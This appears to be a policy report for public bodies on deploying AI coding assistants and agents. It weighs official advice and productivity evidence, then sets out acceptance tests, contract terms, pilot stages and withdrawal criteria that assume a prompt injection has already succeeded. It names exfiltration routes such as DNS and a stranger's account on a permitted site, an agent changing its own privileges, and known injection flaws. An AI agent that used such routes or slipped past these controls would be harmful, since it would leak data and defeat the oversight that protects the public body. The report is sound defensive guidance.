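After modelling the threats from an assistant, a public body still has to decide whether to deploy it, and the published advice conflicts. The AI Now Institute advises against AI agents in sensitive settings, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies accept them for low-risk tasks, and the UK Government warns that banning coding assistants also carries risks.

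### Whether to deploy at all

AI Now argues that the weakness lies in the design of the model, so limiting an agent's autonomy makes attacks harder without removing the cause. It recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data if at least one of these is true:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach a security-critical environment, such as the machine it runs on, configuration files or remote services.
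- An automated system processes its output without cleaning it first.
- People use its output to make decisions about security or safety.

No published test refutes the argument about the model, but the first condition goes further than the argument supports. If an agent runs a stranger's code on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection, an attacker who takes complete control of it gains almost nothing. AI Now's own Friendly Fire attack was serious because the hostile program ran on the user's machine.

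The last condition is harder to address because limiting an agent's authority doesn't help much, so AI Now's advice is most convincing for an assistant that decides on its own which alerts to dismiss. Even then, a public body should compare the assistant with its current process, because an overworked team that leaves most alerts unread also misses attacks.

The agencies argue that an organisation controls what an agent can reach, so it can limit the harm even when it can't predict the agent's behaviour. They put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and want safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. For most coding agents, this approach is better than a ban. But the body that classifies a use as low-risk is usually the one that wants the product, so it should have to prove that the agent can't reach anything valuable.

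The UK Government gives three reasons not to prohibit or delay coding assistants: departments may fall behind in productivity, developers may enjoy their work less, and some will use unapproved tools. The third is the most persuasive, since an unapproved tool comes with no contract, central settings or logs. There is also some evidence that developers are reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, but required them to do a random half without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

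This is a reason to give staff an approved assistant, but a completion tool or a well-isolated agent might be enough. A body can also check whether providing one reduces unapproved use among its own staff. In NCSC-IE's example of a browser assistant, the department searches for unapproved AI tools every month to verify that staff have moved to the approved one and aren't using both.

### The time savings in the UK trial

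The main British evidence on productivity is the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). It covers a trial of GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist from November 2024 to February 2025, and reports an average saving of 56 minutes per working day, or about 28 days a year.

Participants estimated their own daily time savings in a survey, in steps of ten minutes from 0 to 120, and nobody timed their work. The published report describes no control group. Staff redeemed 1,273 licences, but the main analysis used only 424 survey responses. If everybody else had saved nothing, the average across all 1,273 would have been about 19 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that respondents may have been too optimistic and that savings on different tasks may overlap. The usage data can't settle whether the estimates are accurate, because a month of it is missing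 and most of it came from Copilot.

METR's research gives a specific reason to distrust such estimates. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, and METR found that developers' own estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable. Its later data suggest that AI had begun to save time:

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
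|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the saving, because the keenest users of AI declined to take part or withheld tasks. The 56 minutes saved are roughly an eighth of a civil servant's working day, which fits both of the later results. The British figure is therefore plausible, but a public body should not present it as a measurement in a business case.

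The published trial report gives no security results. Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants* relays a government statement that only 15% of the generated code was used without edits, and that this showed engineers were checking it. The trial's own figure is that Copilot users accepted 15.8% of suggested lines. Developers can accept a line and edit it later, or reject one because it isn't useful, so this figure doesn't show how carefully they checked the code. Participants also had help that other staff may not get. According to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, they received bespoke training and support throughout.

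The trial mainly covered tools that suggest code and answer questions, so a department cannot use time saved by code completion to justify the risk of an agent that runs commands unattended.

### Evidence from the vendor, a tester and the public body

The vendor knows how the product works but has a reason to present it well and can't see the buyer's network. An independent tester can try to break the buyer's installation, but only for a limited time. The public body is responsible for the controls around the product and must show that they work.

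Official guidance asks for some of the evidence below. The items marked "inference" follow from the attacks and tests described earlier. A vendor could fairly reply that no authority has asked for them in this form.

| Who supplies it | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A description of which parts run on the buyer's machines, in the vendor's cloud and at the company that supplies the model | NCSC-IE asks for system documentation and a check of the vendor's own suppliers |
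| Vendor | A list of what each tool can read, change and contact, and what enforces each limit on the buyer's operating system | Inference |
| Vendor | The default model, approval mode, sandbox and network access, including in a build pipeline | Inference |
| Vendor | Test reports that state the configuration, the attacks, the number of attempts and the useful work completed | Inference |
| Vendor | For each past flaw, the dates of the report, the fix and the notice to customers, plus the reports it closed as intended behaviour | NCSC-IE asks for the patching record; the rest is inference |
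| Independent tester | Results of adaptive attacks on the configuration that staff will use | NCSC-IE asks for a red team or outside verification; adaptive attacks are inference |
| Public body | Proof that its network limits, credential limits, logs and shut-off work | NCSC-IE covers logs and shut-off; the Australian Signals Directorate covers attempts to get past safeguards |

A vendor's average time to fix a flaw can leave out the flaws it never fixed, so the buyer should ask for the full list of flaws. An old flaw with no fix date may be more informative than the average.

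The tester should work for the public body and have access to the product's documentation, the pipeline settings and, if possible, the source code. Microsoft's researchers, for example, needed the source code to find the flaw in Claude Code's GitHub action. A tester who has only a login and two days may check very little and still write a reassuring report.

NCSC-IE wants organisations to write down their readiness criteria before testing begins, and to get formal sign-off against them before deployment. A team that has spent months on a purchase will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Criteria written in advance make that harder if they are specific, such as "the agent's credential cannot open a second repository" rather than "the agent is acceptably secure".

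### How much evidence each use needs

A small team can't collect all this evidence for every product, and a completion tool doesn't need all of it. The four grades below are an inference, though some of the grounds for refusal come from published advice. Each grade also requires the evidence for the grades above it in the table.

| Grade and use | Evidence before staff use it for real work | What would justify refusal |
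|---|---|---|
| 1. Completion or chat without tools | What text leaves the machine, who keeps it, and proof that another person reviews code before release | The supplier may train on the body's code, or developers cannot keep secrets out of the files it reads |
| 2. An assistant that reads and advises, such as a code reviewer that cannot run code | Proof that it cannot change or send anything, and tests of how often hostile text makes it miss a problem | Another system acts on its answer automatically, or nobody checks what it dismisses |
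| 3. An agent that acts once a person approves | The list of permissions, the independent test and all the relevant acceptance tests | The approval dialog can hide what will happen, a project's files can grant approval, or the agent can change a live service directly |
| 4. An agent that acts without approval, including one that closes alerts | The same tests repeated without approvals, a rehearsed shut-off, and notice of changes in the contract | One successful injection could release software, expose personal data or hide a serious attack, and only the model stands in the way |

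The UK Government indirectly supports the first ground for refusal. It recommends business contracts or locally run models because most free and personal products record what users type and train on it. It also calls direct access to a live service an unacceptable risk. The recommendation to refuse an assistant whose answers feed straight into another system comes from AI Now.

The grade should depend on the most autonomous mode a user can switch on, regardless of how managers expect staff to use the product. If a developer can turn on automatic approval with one setting, the product belongs in grade 4 until the body has blocked that setting on every machine.

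Approval may be a poor dividing line, since the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. Grade 3 therefore requires almost as much evidence as grade 4. An agent that works without approval on an empty disposable machine may well be safer than one that asks permission on a developer's laptop, and it should pass the grade 4 tests easily.

A high score for resisting injections shouldn't outweigh any of these grounds for refusal, because each describes a harm that a single successful injection would cause.

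### Acceptance tests that assume the injection worked

Most security tests of these products check whether hostile text can steer the model. In an acceptance test, the tester can instead assume that an attacker already controls the agent, and check what the surrounding controls still prevent. This does not require hostile text, because the tester can run a harmless program with the agent's identity and permissions.

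The vendor should provide a way for the tester to operate each of the agent's tools directly. The tester needs to try all of them, since a sandbox may cover only some. Asking the agent to misbehave is a weaker test, because if it refuses, the tester learns about the model but not whether the control would have blocked the action.

| What the tester does | Result required to pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
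| Plants dummy credentials wherever real ones might sit | The agent can't read any that its task doesn't need, and the security team gets an alarm within 15 minutes if anyone uses one | Inference |
| Tries the agent's real credential on a second repository, on the release service and after its expiry time | The receiving service refuses every request | Inference from the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on minimum access |
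| Sends a harmless message to an unlisted website, through the domain name system and to a stranger's account on a permitted site | No message arrives, and the log shows each attempt | Inference |
| Tries to change every file that can start a program, approve a tool or instruct the agent | The file stays the same, or the new version waits for a reviewer and nothing loads it | Inference from the Australian Signals Directorate's ban on agents changing their own privileges |
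| Gives the logs to an analyst who did not watch the tests | The analyst lists every action in order, with the identity used, the data read and the destination | NCSC-IE asks for logs that can reconstruct an incident |
| Has a named member of staff stop the agent in the middle of a task | The agent and every program it started stop, its credentials no longer work, and no scheduled run restarts it | NCSC-IE asks for kill switches and for trained staff with authority to intervene |
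| Sets a triage assistant to close every alert | The most serious alerts still reach an analyst | Inference |

Each test of a blocked action needs a matching test of a permitted one. For example, the agent should fail to open an off-limits repository and succeed in opening one it is allowed to access. Otherwise, a broken installation that cannot open any repository would pass every test.

Many products will fail the test that uses a stranger's account on a permitted site. The body could remove the site from the permitted list, or route the traffic through a proxy that checks the account. If it can do neither, it should assume that data could leak through the site and keep confidential data away from the agent.

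The log test often shows that a product recorded the commands an agent ran but not the text it had just read, so the analyst cannot tell an injection from an ordinary mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Such logs will contain personal data and perhaps passwords, so the public body has to protect them as carefully as the systems they describe. The analyst should also find every action, because a single missed action could be the one that sent the data out.

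Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a credential that an attacker has already copied. If staff stop the agent after 5 minutes and its credential lasts an hour, the attacker could use it for another 55 minutes. The tester should therefore also try a copied credential after the shut-off.

These tests need few repetitions, unlike tests of a model, because an ordinary access check normally returns the same result every time. But the public body has to run them on each kind of machine in use, including the build pipeline and contractors' laptops.

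### Terms to put in the contract

Test results go out of date when the vendor changes the product, so the contract has to cover such changes. Governments have begun to write suitable clauses, though few are designed for coding agents.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, a model contract for Australian government buyers, includes clauses on logging and a "circuit breaker" for intervening in or disengaging the AI system. The seller must report a known or reasonably suspected security incident immediately, and the buyer doesn't pay for any period when such an incident prevents use of the product. Terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree" have no effect, which is helpful with developer tools that staff install themselves. An optional clause requires the seller to undergo an independent security assessment and report any later change that affects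 the security described in the assessment.

The template covers AI that a seller provides as a cloud service and excludes software on the buyer's premises. A coding agent runs partly in the cloud and partly on the buyer's laptop, so the buyer should add terms for the program on the laptop.

In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) also published newer advice on AI agents for Australian agencies, as an addendum to the government's AI technical standard. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance that leaves the standard's existing requirements in place.

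The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has drafted a contract clause. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to give advance notice of certain changes and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). It also let the government benchmark and monitor the systems, and suspend one if the contractor didn't address the government's concerns.

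GSA then revised the clause and invited comments on the new draft until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It left open whether formal rulemaking would follow, so buyers should treat the draft as a model, not law. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the clause's duties would also apply to companies with no direct contract with the government. That would help a public body whose coding assistant runs on another company's model.

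Some features of the revision could weaken it for this purpose. PubKGroup reports exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental uses of a language model, and a vendor might argue that an assistant built into a code editor qualifies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would not have to document trade secrets, so a vendor might withhold details of its harness on those grounds. Crowell & Moring also reports that contractors would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could terminate the contract for cause, so it is important for a buyer to have a separate right to suspend use immediately.

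The terms below draw on these documents. All the time periods except the 72 hours are inferences, and a buyer should treat them as starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the default approval mode or the available tools, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes | Parker Poe and the Digital Transformation Agency for notice of some changes; defaults are inference |
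| Right to test and publish | The body and its tester may attack their own installation and publish the results 90 days after reporting them | Parker Poe for government benchmarking; publication is inference |
| Incident reports | A first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | PubKGroup for the 72 hours |
| Disclosure of weaknesses | Notice within 10 working days of confirming a serious weakness, even if nobody has exploited it | Inference |
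| Control over versions | The body may keep a tested model and product version for 60 days after a replacement appears, and still gets security fixes | Inference; the UK Government advises monitoring plugin and model versions |
| Suspension | The body may stop using the product at once and stop paying while a security incident prevents its use | Parker Poe and the Digital Transformation Agency |

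The Windsurf flaw shows why the right to publish needs a fixed date. A 90-day limit would have expired about three weeks before the vendor acknowledged Wiz's report. Publication also helps other public bodies, which may use the same product but lack the money to test it.

Vendors can reasonably object to holding back versions, because a newer model may resist injection better and running old ones costs money. Sixty days is meant to give a body time to retest without falling far behind. A small council may not get any of these terms from a large vendor unless it buys through a central purchasing agreement. If the vendor won't give notice of model changes, the council can still use the product where none of its controls depends on the model, which in practice rules out grade 4.

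Contracts with outside suppliers also need terms on AI use, because a company that writes software for a public body may be using a coding agent on the body's code, whether or not the body has approved one for its own staff. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes separate model clauses for services in which the seller may use AI, such as consultancy work where AI helps prepare reports.

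### A pilot in four stages

The staged deployment that the agencies recommend needs a timetable. In NCSC-IE's example, a small group of staff uses the browser assistant for four weeks before a wider release. A coding agent can do more damage, so four weeks is better treated as the minimum for each stage that involves real work. The stages themselves are an inference:

1. Security staff run the acceptance tests on an installation that holds only invented data.
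2. A few developers use the agent on one public repository, on disposable machines, and approve its actions.
3. The same developers use it on one private repository, with a credential that works nowhere else.
4. The agent works without approval inside its sandbox, on the kinds of task it handled in the earlier stages.

Before each new stage, the public body repeats the acceptance tests in the new configuration and explains every alarm from the previous stage. A pilot with no alarms is weak evidence of security, because nobody may have attacked it. Security staff can learn more from the pilot by using a planted credential without warning and timing the response.

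The pilot can also produce a better estimate of the benefit than the UK trial did. The body could choose by lot which teams start first and compare them with the teams still waiting. METR notes that assigning AI by developer rather than by task makes small effects harder to detect, and with 40 developers only a large difference would show. The comparison should include review and rework time, since some of METR's participants said that AI changed the quality of their work. It should also avoid the holidays, which disrupted the middle month of the UK trial.

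### When to retest and when to withdraw

A retest can be limited to the evidence that a change has put in doubt:

| Event | What to repeat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or its standing instructions | The independent tester's attacks | NCSC-IE asks for a retest; the choice of test is inference |
| The product, a plugin or the operating system gets a new version | The tests of settings, outbound traffic and logs | Inference |
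| The agent gets a new tool, credential or permitted destination | The credential and outbound tests | Inference |
| The agent gets more autonomy | Everything, at the new level | The Australian Signals Directorate advises evaluating different levels of autonomy |
| Researchers publish an attack on this product or a similar one | A harmless version of that attack, or a written answer from the vendor | Inference |
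| Six months pass without any of these | A sample of all the tests | NCSC-IE asks for regular tests; six months is inference |

An update can also reset a setting without anybody noticing. For this reason, the department in NCSC-IE's example checks every month that the vendor still isn't training on its data. The same check could cover the approval mode and the sandbox.

The body should decide in advance what will make it suspend the assistant, because the decision will be harder once staff rely on it. These conditions are an inference:

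- Somebody uses a planted credential outside a test.
- The agent acts on a system that isn't on its approved list.
- The logs stop, or cannot account for something the agent did.
- A control fails its acceptance test on a live installation.
- The vendor changes the model without notice, and one of the controls depends on the model's behaviour.

The agencies recommend automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so the first response doesn't have to wait for a meeting. The public body should withdraw a suspended product if it can't restore the failed control by a date it sets at the start. It should also withdraw the product if the vendor says a serious weakness is intended behaviour and no outside control covers it, or if the measured benefit doesn't justify the cost of keeping the controls working.

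NCSC-IE also asks organisations retiring an assistant to confirm that no business process has come to depend on it, but retirement is a late stage to discover this. If the invented benefits agency switched off its triage assistant, its analysts would have about 600 alerts a day to read instead of 100. Before deployment, the agency needs to rehearse a day without the assistant, with a plan for which alerts the analysts would read first and who would help them.
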